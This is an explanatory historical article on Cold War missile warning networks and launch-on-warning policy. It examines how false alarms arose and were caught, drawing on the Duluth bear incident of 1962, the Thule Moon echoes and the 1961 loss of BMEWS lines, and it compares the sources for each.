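# Automated alarms and launch on warning: how a sensor fault can become a command

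## What lies between a sensor and a launch order, and what is launch on warning?

Military alarm networks carry signals from sensors to distant bases and command posts, where people or machines act on them, often within minutes. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built large networks of this kind to warn of nuclear attack. These networks carry two kinds of signal. An alarm reports a condition, such as an intruder at a fence or a missile leaving its silo, without specifying a response. A command tells its receiver what to do, and the receiver is trained or wired to do it. A manual can distinguish the two, but both travel over a wire as pulses, sometimes on the same circuit. A receiver with standing orders to act at once on a certain alarm will in practice treat that alarm as a command, whatever its sender meant. A fault that produces a false report can then also trigger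 an action.

### From the physical event to the launch

The steps from one side's missile launch to the other side's reply are a physical event, detection by a sensor, signal processing, transmission, display, human assessment, protective measures, authorisation and the launch of the reply. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described how the early steps worked in the United States. The physical event was the heat of a burning rocket motor, which infrared satellites detected and the system compared with the signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Minutes later, radars could follow the missile itself. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain, watched for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) fired from land, and the Pave Paws radars watched for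 submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) off the US coasts.

The results went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warnings of air and missile attack on North America, had one inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until 1992, had one in Nebraska. The Pentagon had the other two, one of them a standby in Maryland.

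Satellite and Pave Paws data went directly to all four posts. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so a duty officer at SAC could compare two displays of a submarine-launched attack. All other sensors, including BMEWS, reported only to NORAD, and the other posts depended on NORAD's account of what those sensors had found. NORAD also constantly sent filler messages over the circuits that would carry news of a real attack, to check that the lines were open.

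Everything up to and including the display could run automatically, and people made the decisions after that. If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts opened a missile display conference, which ended when NORAD's commander judged whether a threat existed. If he thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could direct the first steps to protect forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one as of October 1980.

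No officer was allowed to start using nuclear weapons unless the president or a successor authorised it, according to *MX Missile Basing*, an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress that drew on House hearings from 1974. The rule may not have been absolute. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman ICBM launch officer whose account the National Security Archive (2019) relies on, described instructions that delegated authority to top commanders in advance.

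Lower in the chain of command, people had less discretion than the formal scheme suggests. Hart and Goldwater insisted that trained people judged the data at every step and that only they could direct action. But until a change in 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force on *any* indication of missile attack. Those instructions left him very little to decide, so an alarm on his screen was close to a command.

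The Soviet Union went further towards automation with a system called Perimeter. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Perimeter could use special rockets to relay launch orders to missiles in their silos, under conditions such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A few people in a deep bunker still had to launch those rockets.

### False alarms and missed attacks

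A false alarm is a warning when there is no attack, and a missed attack is a real one that produces no warning, or no warning that anyone believes in time. Designers can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other.

An infrared satellite measures brightness, and many things other than missiles are bright. If the system reports anything above a threshold *t*, the false-alarm probability is the chance that the background alone exceeds *t*, and the miss probability is the chance that a real missile's signal falls below it. Lowering *t* reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. As long as the brightest glare can be brighter than the dimmest missile, no threshold eliminates both errors.

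Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, found a similar idea in a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is now responsible for US nuclear forces. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes the instruction's definition of detection as distinguishing a launch or nuclear explosion from noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference. On this account, operators can adjust the rate of "anomalous" reports but cannot reduce it to zero. The right rate depends on the consequences of a mistake. For short-range missiles fired at forces in the field, Strategic Command accepts more false reports in exchange for speed, because a warning that comes after impact is useless. For an attack on the United States, it requires warning that is both timely and "unambiguous".

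Setting sensors to be highly sensitive creates a lot of work for the command posts. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, over sensor pickups or changes to the sensors that involved no threatening launch, and another 78 over detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 over possible threats. Hart and Goldwater attributed these numbers to the need for a system that would not miss a launch. Some sensors were much less reliable than others. A White House briefing paper from early in the Nixon administration, published by the National Security Archive, said that 50 percent of the first indications from over-the-horizon radar were false.

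The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that time pressure could lead a president to make either of the same two errors, leaving a real attack unanswered or ordering a nuclear response to a false warning.

### Two kinds of physics

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Adding a second sensor of a different kind can improve on that tradeoff, and the US system relied on one. Under its rule, called dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor using different physics must agree before anyone judges an attack real. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile's motor while it burns, and a radar detects the echo from a solid object in flight. Sunlight on a cloud might look hot to the satellite, but the radar would find no warhead-like object to track. Orbiting debris gives the radar a clear echo, but it has no burning motor for the satellite to detect.

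Requiring both sensors to agree lowers the chance of a false alarm more when their errors are more independent. It also raises the risk of missing a real attack, because an attack that either sensor misses goes unconfirmed. Agreement takes time too, since the radar cannot detect a missile until it comes into view.

Using sensors that rely on different physics protects only the sensor end of the chain. Once the two streams of data pass through one computer or down one line, a single fault there can corrupt both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. An officer further along may then see two reports that agree but both depend on the same machine, which may be broken.

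### What is left of thirty minutes

An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly from the Soviet Union to the missile fields of the central United States. BMEWS alone gave roughly 15 minutes' warning. The infrared satellites that came into service in the early 1970s raised that to between 25 and 30 minutes. The Office of Technology Assessment worked out how a hypothetical future launch system might use that time. It assumed better equipment than was then in service, so its figures are, if anything, generous.

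| Minutes after launch | ICBM attack on silos in the central United States |
|---|---|
| Almost at once | Satellites give the number and type of missiles and their approximate launch points |
| About 5 | Satellite data give a rough idea of the region under attack |
| About 15 | Radars predict where the warheads will land |
| 20 to 25 | Last moment for a decision to launch |
| About 30 | Warheads arrive |

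So a president has five to ten minutes between receiving the first detailed picture of the attack and the last moment when a decision would still be useful. The president could decide earlier, but would have only satellite data to go on.

Even that window depends on how long an order takes to become a launch, and estimates in the documents collected by the National Security Archive vary widely. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, allowed four minutes to decode and transmit the launch command and 11 more for the crews to receive, authenticate and execute it. Those 15 minutes, out of the 30, would require the president to decide at about the moment the radar picture arrived. RAND, a research organisation close to the Air Force, estimated in a 1975 study that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision, which moves the deadline to around minute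 23. Blair, who had done the crews' job, thought the 11-minute figure was out of date and said that launching took three minutes at most.

People in the White House seem to have assumed there would be little time to respond. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, expected a president to have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a colleague's memoir quoted by the National Security Archive.

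Submarine-launched missiles leave far less time. A missile from a submarine near the coast could reach Washington in 5 to 10 minutes and the central United States in 8 to 15. The Office of Technology Assessment did not expect such missiles to be the main threat to hardened silos, but command posts and communications stations are soft targets, and without them nobody can assess a warning or send an order. A 1981 Pentagon report considered a case in which the attacks on command and communications came 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. It found no combination of systems and procedures that would allow time to assess the warning, decide and send out the orders.

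### Launch on warning and its alternatives

Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. It comes slightly later than pre-emption, which is a first strike made in the belief that the enemy is about to attack. The slowest policy is to ride out an attack, establish what happened, and then retaliate with whatever weapons survive. That policy relies little on warning sensors but heavily on the weapons' ability to survive. The National Security Archive traces the appeal of launch on warning to the late 1950s, when planners doubted that they would get the advance intelligence that pre-emption needs and disliked the idea of waiting to be hit. Jerome Wiesner, a presidential science adviser, noted in 1959 that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch could give enough time to fire American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed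 them.

"Launch under attack" has several meanings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff used it, like "launch on warning", to mean a launch after detection and before the first impact. SAC, according to Blair, used it for a somewhat later launch, made after the attack was confirmed but without waiting for evidence of massive destruction. The RAND study called for stronger evidence than a satellite warning and considered whether a president should first have confirmed reports of explosions on US soil. Russian specialists often take the English phrase to mean a launch after warheads have exploded.

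Confusion over these terms persists. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Montoya and Kemp described the US posture as one that permits a launch once "multiple, independent sensors" detect an attack, and argued that launch on warning would be a better name for it. A reply, War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, countered with a State Department statement that the United States has no launch-on-warning doctrine. The disagreement is partly about words. For any such policy, it helps to ask whether a warhead must explode before the launch and how many sensors must agree.

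It also matters whether the policy permits launch on warning or requires it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, defenders of the present US posture stress that nothing requires a president to launch on warning and that US forces can withstand a first attack. The Office of Technology Assessment listed a more automatic arrangement as a logical possibility, without recommending it, in which the president chooses responses in advance for given sets of warning data and the system executes them unless he intervenes. It even considered "wiring" the responses into the missile force, in which case an alarm would lead directly to a launch command.

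### What a commander can take back

A warning triggers other actions long before any launch decision. When a horn called the klaxon sounds, alert crews board their aircraft and start the engines. They then take off on a scramble order. A commander can stop the process at each of these stages, and bombers in flight can turn back if a recall order reaches them. Commanders can also raise or lower the defence readiness condition, or DEFCON, a scale that runs from 5 in normal peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent or under way.

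Hart and Goldwater called sending crews to their aircraft and starting the engines "modest steps". They thought SAC's commander must have the authority to order them, because an aircraft on the ground has only minutes to escape an incoming missile. That seems right, but a step that one side can reverse can still alarm the other, which may notice the bombers before it learns of the recall. A recall also works only if the order reaches the crew and they believe it.

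A missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be recalled after launch. According to the National Security Archive, analysts on the National Security Council's Planning Board noted this difference while BMEWS was still in preparation, and they doubted that US doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's information alone. Two decades later, President Reagan's nuclear directive made a similar distinction. It required US forces to be ready to launch the recallable bombers on warning, but the country was not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". The Office of Technology Assessment mentioned a suggestion for a means of disarming missiles after launch if the president overruled a decision that others had made. Without one, a false warning must be discovered before the crews carry out the launch order.

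## How did an intruder alarm in Duluth sound the take-off order at Volk Field?

On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence. The alarm that followed sent the crews of nuclear-armed fighters running to their aircraft. In the best-known version, this happened at Volk Field in Wisconsin, about 220 miles from Duluth, because someone had wired Volk Field's intruder alarm to the klaxon that orders a take-off. Nearly every retelling goes back to The Limits of Safety (1993), a book by the political scientist Scott Sagan.

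Historians at the Air Defense Command, the part of the US Air Force that ran the fighters, wrote about the crisis soon afterwards. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, describes the guard, the figure and a mistaken take-off order. But it places the fighters at Duluth and does not mention faulty wiring, so the best-known part of the story has weaker support than its fame suggests.

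### Why nuclear-armed fighters were at Volk Field

The aircraft in both versions was the F-106, an interceptor (a fighter built to shoot down bombers). In January 1962 the Air Defense Command began keeping a third of its interceptors ready to take off within 15 minutes, because a Soviet missile attack might give no more warning than that. The 30th Air Division, whose area included both Duluth and Volk Field, had nine squadrons. All nine were based at likely targets, because seven shared a base with strategic forces and the other two, including Duluth's, shared one with an air defence control centre.

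The division had two plans for saving its aircraft. With about 15 minutes' warning, it would "flush" the alert fighters, meaning they would take off at once to escape the attack and land later wherever a runway survived. With at least 12 hours' notice, it would move them to dispersal fields. One of these was Volk Field, an Air National Guard base that was fully operational only during summer training.

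In October 1962 the dispersal fields could refuel and restart a visiting fighter, but they had no equipment even for minor repairs. Planners expected aircraft to stay for a few hours, but some stayed for a month. Volk Field had one hangar available, and its doorway was 18 inches too low for an F-106's tail. Nobody had an adequate way to keep the nuclear rockets warm on aircraft parked in the open. A safety officer who visited on 7 November found no radar to guide landings in bad weather, no aircraft shelters and too few bomb-disposal staff.

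Fighters were certainly at Volk Field on the night of 25 October. When the order to disperse came on 22 October, bad weather had closed Volk Field, so Duluth's 11th squadron sent its aircraft to North Dakota and moved them to Volk Field the next day. Fighters from Selfridge, a base in Michigan, arrived on 25 October. *Standing Tall During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heaton, 2012) reports that pilots at Selfridge had been sitting in their cockpits, sometimes with the engine running, and that maintenance crews had been sleeping in the hangars between shifts.

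A base would want to hear at once about an intruder at another base, because saboteurs might strike several together just before an attack. The division had scattered thirty or forty armed fighter jets over poorly fenced fields, and on 26 October it had 84 air policemen and five trained helpers to guard them all. A sentry at Volk Field who heard about trouble at Duluth could at least watch his own fence more closely.

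Few lines could have carried such news. Most dispersal fields had a single, non-tactical line to the sector that controlled them, and Volk Field's sector was Sault Ste Marie, not Duluth. The division had ordered extra voice and teletype circuits on 22 October, but headquarters later rejected the teletype orders as unjustified.

### The familiar story, link by link

Sagan retold the story in an interview for Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021). A slightly different version comes from a widely copied list of nuclear mishaps, which bhenry (2007) pasted into *Duluth*, a discussion thread on a website for people who had flown or maintained the F-106. Together the two accounts describe six links between the fence at Duluth and the runway at Volk Field.

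The sequence began with the judgement of a guard at the Duluth Sector Direction Center. This was a computerised control room from which controllers guided interceptors to their targets, so it was an obvious place for a saboteur to start. At about 11 p.m. Central Standard Time the guard saw something climbing the fence, and he could not have known much more than that. It is hard to fault him for sounding the alarm without waiting to see what it was, because an intruder alarm is meant to bring more guards quickly, and a false one should do no more harm than an hour's lost sleep.

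His alarm then set off sabotage alarms at all the bases in the area. According to the mishap list, this happened automatically. People at the other bases would have learned that there was an intruder alarm, but not that one guard had raised it after seeing one figure. A phone call would have given them those details, though more slowly. In early November the Air Defense Command adopted a procedure that relied on people to pass on the news. A sentry who suspected sabotage told his base's security control, the report went up through the command posts, and a second, more serious report followed only if an initial investigation could not rule out sabotage. An airman who took a short cut through a restricted area soon triggered the procedure by accident, and it worked very well. McMullen and colleagues do not connect the procedure with the Duluth alarm.

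The third link was the fault itself. At Volk Field the incoming signal set off the klaxon that gave the order to take off. This step was entirely automatic, and nobody on the field could have heard anything wrong, since the klaxon sounded just as it would for a real order. Testing the klaxon alone would have shown only that it worked. To expose the mistake, a test had to begin with the sabotage alarm at Duluth and end with a person listening at Volk Field. The accounts do not record who did the wiring, when they did it, or whether anyone tested it. The first dispersed F-106s reached Volk Field only a day after the order to disperse, so a rushed installation is plausible, but that is a guess. The fault fits a general pattern that Sagan's work stresses. *Limits of safety*, a Stanford conference paper with almost the same title as his book, argues that redundant safety devices in complex organisations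 often create hidden common-mode failures.

The alarm next reached the crews, who knew that the country was on high alert and that nobody was supposed to be holding drills. They had no way to tell a wiring fault from an attack. A rule requiring them to hear a spoken or coded confirmation before taxiing would have stopped the error here, but it would also have slowed their response to a real attack somewhat.

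According to Sagan, the error ended when a commander at Volk Field called Duluth for last-minute confirmation and learned that there was no attack. He was the first person in the sequence to look for information that had not come through the alarm. If the line had been busy or dead, he would have had to choose between holding the aircraft on a hunch and letting them take off.

He then drove onto the runway with his lights flashing and shouted at the pilots not to launch. Some retellings say Volk Field had no control tower, which would explain why he used a car instead of a radio. The official history makes this plausible but does not confirm it. McMullen and colleagues report that Volk Field had only limited navigation aids, and that the division had to search for enough tower operators to staff the dispersal fields around the clock.

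Accounts differ on how close the aircraft came to leaving. Sagan told Racket that the pilots had started their engines. In the mishap list, the aircraft were already starting down the runway. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's short retelling, *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, the pilots board and a commander blocks "the plane" with his car. In *Did a Minnesota Bear Almost Cause World War III?*, by the blogger Beach Combing (2014), an official drives a truck at fighters that are revving for take-off. These reports are probably not independent, and the differences seem to have come from retelling.

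### What the Air Force wrote at the time

James Russell, who wrote the official history's chapter on the 30th Air Division, recorded several sabotage alerts during the crisis, all groundless, and called the one at Duluth the most spectacular. He dated it to 0500 Greenwich time on 26 October, which is 11 p.m. on the 25th in Duluth. The guard fired, and "the whole system was alerted." The effects reached as far as the Pinetree Line, a chain of radar stations across southern Canada.

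In his brief account of the mistaken take-off order, the 11th squadron could not identify the signal when the klaxon went off at Duluth, so it flushed its alert aircraft as a precaution. The F-106s were recalled before they left the ground, once the situation became clear. The incident led to changes in the klaxon system "at Duluth" to stop it happening again.

This failure differs from a wiring fault, in which the equipment sends the wrong message and the crews obey it correctly. On Russell's account, the squadron at Duluth heard a sound it could not identify and acted on the more dangerous of the possible meanings. That could have happened even if every circuit was working properly.

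A witness, Tom Rivers, supported this version in bhenry's thread in April 2008. Rivers had been an F-106 crew chief in the 11th squadron. His own aircraft had gone to Volk Field, so he was working nights on one of the eight nuclear-armed fighters in Duluth's alert shelter. One night the klaxon sounded and everyone ran. The fighter he was working on was the first out, flown by a Captain Hardt. Rivers watched it taxi onto the runway and heard the engine speed rise, then saw that the afterburner had not lit and that Hardt was taxiing back. The recall came by radio, he wrote, and "there was no chase car involved."

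Rivers was writing 46 years later and gave no date. He also put the alert level at DEFCON 2, when the air defence forces were at DEFCON 3. But he does not seem to have been repeating the Volk Field version, which bhenry had posted in the same thread a few weeks earlier, because he contradicted it on both the place and the car.

| | Racket's interview with Sagan | McMullen and colleagues | Rivers, in bhenry's thread |
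|---|---|---|---|
| Where the crews responded | Volk Field | Duluth | Duluth |
| Why | A wiring mistake set off the klaxon instead of the sabotage alarm | The squadron could not identify the signal | Someone meant to alert the air police, but the take-off horn sounded |
| How far the aircraft got | Engines started | Not airborne | The first was on the runway |
| What stopped them | A call to Duluth, then a car | A recall, by unspecified means | A radio call |

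It is unclear whether anything happened at Volk Field. According to Racket, Sagan found the incident through declassified documents and freedom-of-information requests, and he may have had papers that Russell did not use. Racket also quotes a pilot, Dan Barry, who it says was on the tarmac at Volk Field that night. Barry told a local newspaper in 2009 that the crews had never before flown with a nuclear weapon on board, and that he remembered almost expecting to see missiles coming in. His remarks show that he was there during the crisis and was frightened, but the quoted words do not mention a klaxon, a wiring fault or a car, and they could describe almost any night that week.

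On the other hand, Russell described Volk Field in detail, down to the height of the hangar door, and mentioned no false take-off order there. He relied on a report by the 343rd Fighter Group, the 11th squadron's parent unit, for both the flush at Duluth and conditions at Volk Field, where the group also had people and aircraft. If the group had received two false take-off orders in one night, it would be odd for its report or his chapter to leave one out, although a short official history can easily miss things.

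One widely read account of the Volk Field incident supports its story by quoting the Air Defense Command on changes to the klaxon system. The quotation matches Russell's sentence about Duluth but leaves out the words "at Duluth". At least part of the documentary support for the Volk Field incident is therefore a record about Duluth.

Both events may have taken place. The alarm went out widely, and crews at two fields could have misread it, or a wiring fault at one could have coincided with confusion at the other. Alternatively, there may have been only one event, and its location may have changed in the retelling because the 11th squadron had F-106s at both fields. The Duluth incident is supported by a record made soon afterward and a witness whose account fits it. The Volk Field incident may well have happened, but the case for it depends on whatever Sagan had in his files. The 343rd's full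 report and any surviving log from Volk Field would probably settle the matter.

### Why the crews took the klaxon as real

In normal times, a crew that hears a klaxon can assume it is a drill and will nearly always be right. During the crisis, crews could not assume this. Rivers remembered being told that there would be no practice scrambles, and according to the mishap list, the crews at Volk Field were told the same. On the West Coast, the Air Defense Command's 28th Air Division cancelled its exercises. A klaxon could then mean only an attack or a mistake, and nobody had prepared the crews for a mistake. Rivers remembered thinking "this is nuclear war" and praying that it was an error.

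The crews had also seen a real dispersal three days earlier, on 22 October, when the command sent a third of its fighters into the air within minutes of the order, before the president had told the country why. Staff at the 28th Air Division's own headquarters learned of it when they heard jets "booming off the runway", and one said later that they had not been sure whether there had been a warning from BMEWS. After that, a sudden order to take off with nuclear weapons no longer seemed far-fetched.

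Even a sceptical crew had good reason to take off. Let *p* be the chance that the signal means an attack, *L* the loss if the aircraft are still on the ground when missiles arrive, and *C* the harm from a needless take-off. Taking off is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If losing the aircraft is a hundred times worse than a needless take-off, a 1 in 100 chance of attack is enough. The 11th squadron's choice to play safe follows this logic. But crews in the alert shelter may underestimate *C* by counting only some wasted fuel and a frightening half-hour, when it also includes the small chance that something goes wrong with a nuclear weapon in flight.

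Because the fighters were slow to launch, the people who caught the error had some time. The alert fighters were supposed to be airborne within 15 minutes, but when inspectors timed the Duluth squadron in August 1962, it took 19 minutes just to get every pilot into his seat. In an exercise that May at another dispersal field, which had no cockpit ladders and an unlit taxiway over a mile long, take-offs took seven or eight minutes on average. The command was working hard to shorten those times, which would also have left less time to discover a mistake.

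### The bear and the rocket

Beach Combing doubts that the intruder was a bear. He passes on a rumour that it was an airman trying to get back into the base unnoticed, and suggests that the Air Force may have invented the bear as a cover story. He is wrong to think that the bear came to light only many years later. Russell's chapter, written soon after the crisis, says investigators concluded that the intruder was "a large animal — probably a bear", and Rivers heard about a black bear within a day or so, although in the fuel storage area rather than on the direction centre's fence.

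The intruder was probably a bear. Bears were common enough around Duluth, and another member of bhenry's thread, who had worked there a year or two earlier, recalled them raiding his dustbins. A late-returning airman is also plausible, because an airman taking a short cut set off the new sabotage procedure a few weeks later, but no source offers any evidence for this explanation beyond the rumour.

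There is less doubt that the F-106's nuclear weapon was the Genie, an unguided rocket. Beach Combing wrote that each F-106 carried a nuclear version of the Falcon, a guided missile, but a reader who had worked on the aircraft's weapons corrected him, saying that the nuclear weapon was the Genie and that the Falcons were separate. The official history supports the reader. It lists one MB-1, the Genie's designation at the time, for each dispersed F-106 in the 28th Air Division, and assigns the nuclear Falcon to an older fighter, the F-102.

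The Genie's warhead had a yield of 1.5 kilotons, about a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's. A pilot would fire it into a formation of bombers to destroy them together, then turn away sharply to escape the blast. Racket reports that the Air Force scattered 161 interceptors with such weapons across the northern United States. It calls them all F-106s, but some were other types.

The F-106 had one seat, and Sagan told Racket that only "the fighter pilot's determination and training" stood between the weapon and its use. On the first dispersal flights, on 22 October, the 28th Air Division's fighters took off fully armed and without safety pins. An officer responsible for nuclear safety in the division wrote that a pilot could have set off a full nuclear explosion "by an inadvertent act". Air Force rules did not allow flights with the MB-1 before DEFCON 1. The division noticed the conflict and asked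 for clarification, but then sent the aircraft anyway, at DEFCON 5.

### What a mistaken take-off could have caused

The aircraft were short-range fighters whose job was to defend North America, although some versions of the story describe bombers racing towards the Soviet Union. A flush was a way to save the fighters, not an order to attack. After take-off, the pilots would have expected ground controllers to guide them to a target, but the controllers had no attack to direct them to. The pilots could still have been recalled by radio.

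A nuclear war would have required a pilot to find an aircraft, take it for a Soviet bomber and fire the Genie. Commanders would then have had to mistake the explosion for a Soviet strike, and the president would have had to order a reply. Sagan said all-out nuclear war would have taken "many steps", and Rivers was sure that the fighters would not have started one. Both seem right, though some of those steps would have been more likely than usual that week.

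Mistaking one aircraft for another was the easiest of these errors. On 23 October SAC moved its bombers to dispersal fields with little or no warning to the air defence forces. The move was "a complete surprise and something of a shock" to them, in Russell's words. Eight B-47 bombers landed at Duluth's airport that night. SAC was also keeping far more bombers in the air than normal, and it had not fully shared their routes with the interceptor crews. A pilot who believed that war had begun and met an unexpected large jet might have fired at an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons. Sagan raised this danger in his book, and Beach Combing, who tries to show that the story is exaggerated, accepts it as possible but unlikely. Beach Combing also worries about an airliner or a light aircraft. An airliner is the more plausible victim, since the air defence command did not consider its nuclear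 warheads usable against low-flying targets.

An ordinary crash was more likely than any of this. During the dispersal on 22 October, an F-106 had already run into the barrier on a poor runway in Indiana. On 19 November a pilot from the 11th squadron at Duluth aborted a take-off, could not stop in time and hit the barrier there. A recalled pilot might also have had to abort a take-off.

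## How did echoes from the Moon and dead telephone lines look like an attack?

Unlike the guard at Duluth, who could at least see that something was on the fence, officers watching for missiles worked thousands of miles from the BMEWS radars and relied entirely on the equipment and telephone lines for information. In October 1960, the new radar at Thule in Greenland picked up strong echoes from the Moon, and its computer misidentified them as missiles. In November 1961, SAC's headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, lost all contact with BMEWS, and its officers had to consider whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the radars.

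### The Moon over Thule

Thule had four fixed search antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each antenna sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS*, an official study for the Air Defense Command. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would pass through the lower fan and then the upper one. The computer could use the two crossings to estimate the missile's path and predict roughly where it would land.

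A radar measures distance by timing an echo. According to Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960), the Thule radars had a design range of up to 3,000 nautical miles, and an echo from that far away takes about 0.037 seconds to return. An echo from the Moon, nearly a quarter of a million miles away, takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses, and a simple receiver matches the echo with the most recent one. Suppose the pulses are 0.04 seconds apart and the lunar echo takes 2.575 seconds. It arrives 0.015 seconds after a later pulse, so the radar places the Moon about 1,400 miles away, well within missile range. This effect, called range ambiguity, probably explains what happened at Thule. The Moon would also have returned an echo each time the beams swept past it, every few seconds, which may be why the alarm went so high.

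On 5 October 1960, an alarm at NORAD's operations centre, then at Ent Air Force Base in Colorado Springs, went to level five, the highest at the time. The display there could show where missiles had come from, where they would land and how many minutes remained before the next impact. No impact predictions followed the alarm, so the staff treated it as false. They also had reason to doubt it because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day.

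The Moon entered the upper fan 20 minutes after the lower one. A missile should have crossed the gap in a minute or two, so the delay was strong evidence against an attack. But BMEWS might give only 15 minutes' warning of a real attack, so this evidence came too late to be much use, and the important clue was the missing impact prediction.

Thule also lacked tracking radars, which might have helped. The original plan included three, which could each follow a single object across the sky and were intended partly to reduce false alarms. They were cut from the first phase because of a spending limit. Work on a single tracker began the same month as the Moon alarm and finished the following July.

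Popular accounts make the alarm more specific than Ray does. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of missiles. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* reports nearly 1,000. It also describes an officer watching the data arrive inside Cheyenne Mountain, but NORAD had not yet started tunnelling there. Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a story in the Washington Star, mentions a false signal of only one ICBM. Ray gives the alarm level but no missile count or percentage. His version deserves the most weight because he wrote it within a few years of the event, from the command's own records.

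SAC's response is less clear. Chiles, who writes about technological accidents, reports in *DEFCON Diaries* (2014), a list of Cold War alerts, that B-47 bomber crews responded at some bases. Fryklund says only that SAC reacted quickly and stopped well short of war. Ray does not mention bombers.

Engineers then changed the system so that lunar echoes no longer reached the computer. Other false alarms soon followed, caused by electrical interference from vehicles driving near the antennas and from signal generators used in maintenance. These alarms involved only one fan, and NORAD's staff did not take them very seriously. The Air Force fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and confined the generators to screened rooms.

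Satellites and their debris were a harder problem because they crossed both fans at Thule and at Clear, the second BMEWS site, in Alaska. The designers expected a missile to do the same. A modification in July 1961 dealt with this. These repairs all seem to have worked, but each came after the problem it fixed had already caused an alarm.

### Four minutes without BMEWS

Fryklund wrote mainly about a different incident, which the Pentagon had kept secret until the day before his story appeared on 1 April 1962. It took place "late last fall", during the Berlin crisis. At about 5 a.m. in Omaha, lights on a board in SAC's underground command post indicated that something had gone wrong with BMEWS. The officers knew that an enemy might well begin an attack by destroying the radars. They told SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs,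 but those lines were dead too.

Neither an attack nor an equipment fault seemed likely. Intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations for an attack, and the Soviet Union did not then have enough missiles and bombers to strike without inviting its own destruction. An equipment fault was supposed to be impossible because duplicate circuits were meant to keep SAC from losing contact with BMEWS and Colorado Springs at the same time. If missiles were already crossing the Arctic, they could land within 15 minutes.

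Without waiting to find out, Power picked up the red telephone that connected him to every SAC base and ordered all alert bombers to taxi to the runways and prepare to take off. Crews ran to aircraft already loaded with hydrogen bombs. After slightly more than four minutes the lines came back, and it was clear that nobody had attacked BMEWS or Colorado Springs. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Twelve and a half minutes after Power's first order, half of SAC's bombers were waiting to take off. He then returned them to routine alert.

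SAC was proud of that figure. President Kennedy had raised its target from a third of the bombers ready within 15 minutes to half, and some officers had doubted that crews and machines could manage it. Fryklund's sources also wanted the public to know that even if Power had sent the bombers off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order to proceed, and he and his superiors would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. The officials were defending their own system, but their account is plausible, since Power could reverse the step he had ordered, and did so.

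According to Fryklund, the cause was apparently a design mistake. Lines meant to back each other up all ran together at one point, and the trouble occurred there. The Pentagon would not say what had broken.

BMEWS data reached SAC only through Colorado Springs. When SAC officers lost the signal, they called Colorado Springs to check and found the telephone line dead too. A single break between Colorado and Nebraska could explain both failures, but the dead line seemed to confirm that the lost signal was a sign of attack.

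Further north, the Air Force had been more careful and given Thule's signals more than one route. One ran through 1,950 miles of submarine cable to Newfoundland and then by microwave relay to Colorado Springs. Another, which opened fully in September 1961, bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador. Fishing trawlers had cut submarine cables, so the second route was a sensible precaution, but it didn't protect against the failure of a shared relay at the other end.

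### The date and the motor

Fryklund wrote "late last fall" but gave no exact date. The usual date, 24 November 1961, fits that description and comes from later accounts. One is Alan Phillips's list of nuclear mishaps, which the blogger Muffett quotes in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*. Chiles gives the same date.

The cause is less certain. According to the copy of Phillips's list published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a motor overheated at a relay station in Colorado and interrupted all the lines. Chiles blames a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay near Colorado Springs, on Black Forest Road, which gave the incident its name. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes the failure to an AT&T switch. A technician's mistake could have made a motor overheat, so these accounts don't necessarily conflict. The overheated motor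 is only a possibility, but all three accounts agree with Fryklund that there was a single point of failure, and that much is well established.

Some later versions also say that SAC lost contact with three BMEWS stations. Fryklund says two, which must be right because the third station, at Fylingdales in England, did not begin operating until September 1963.

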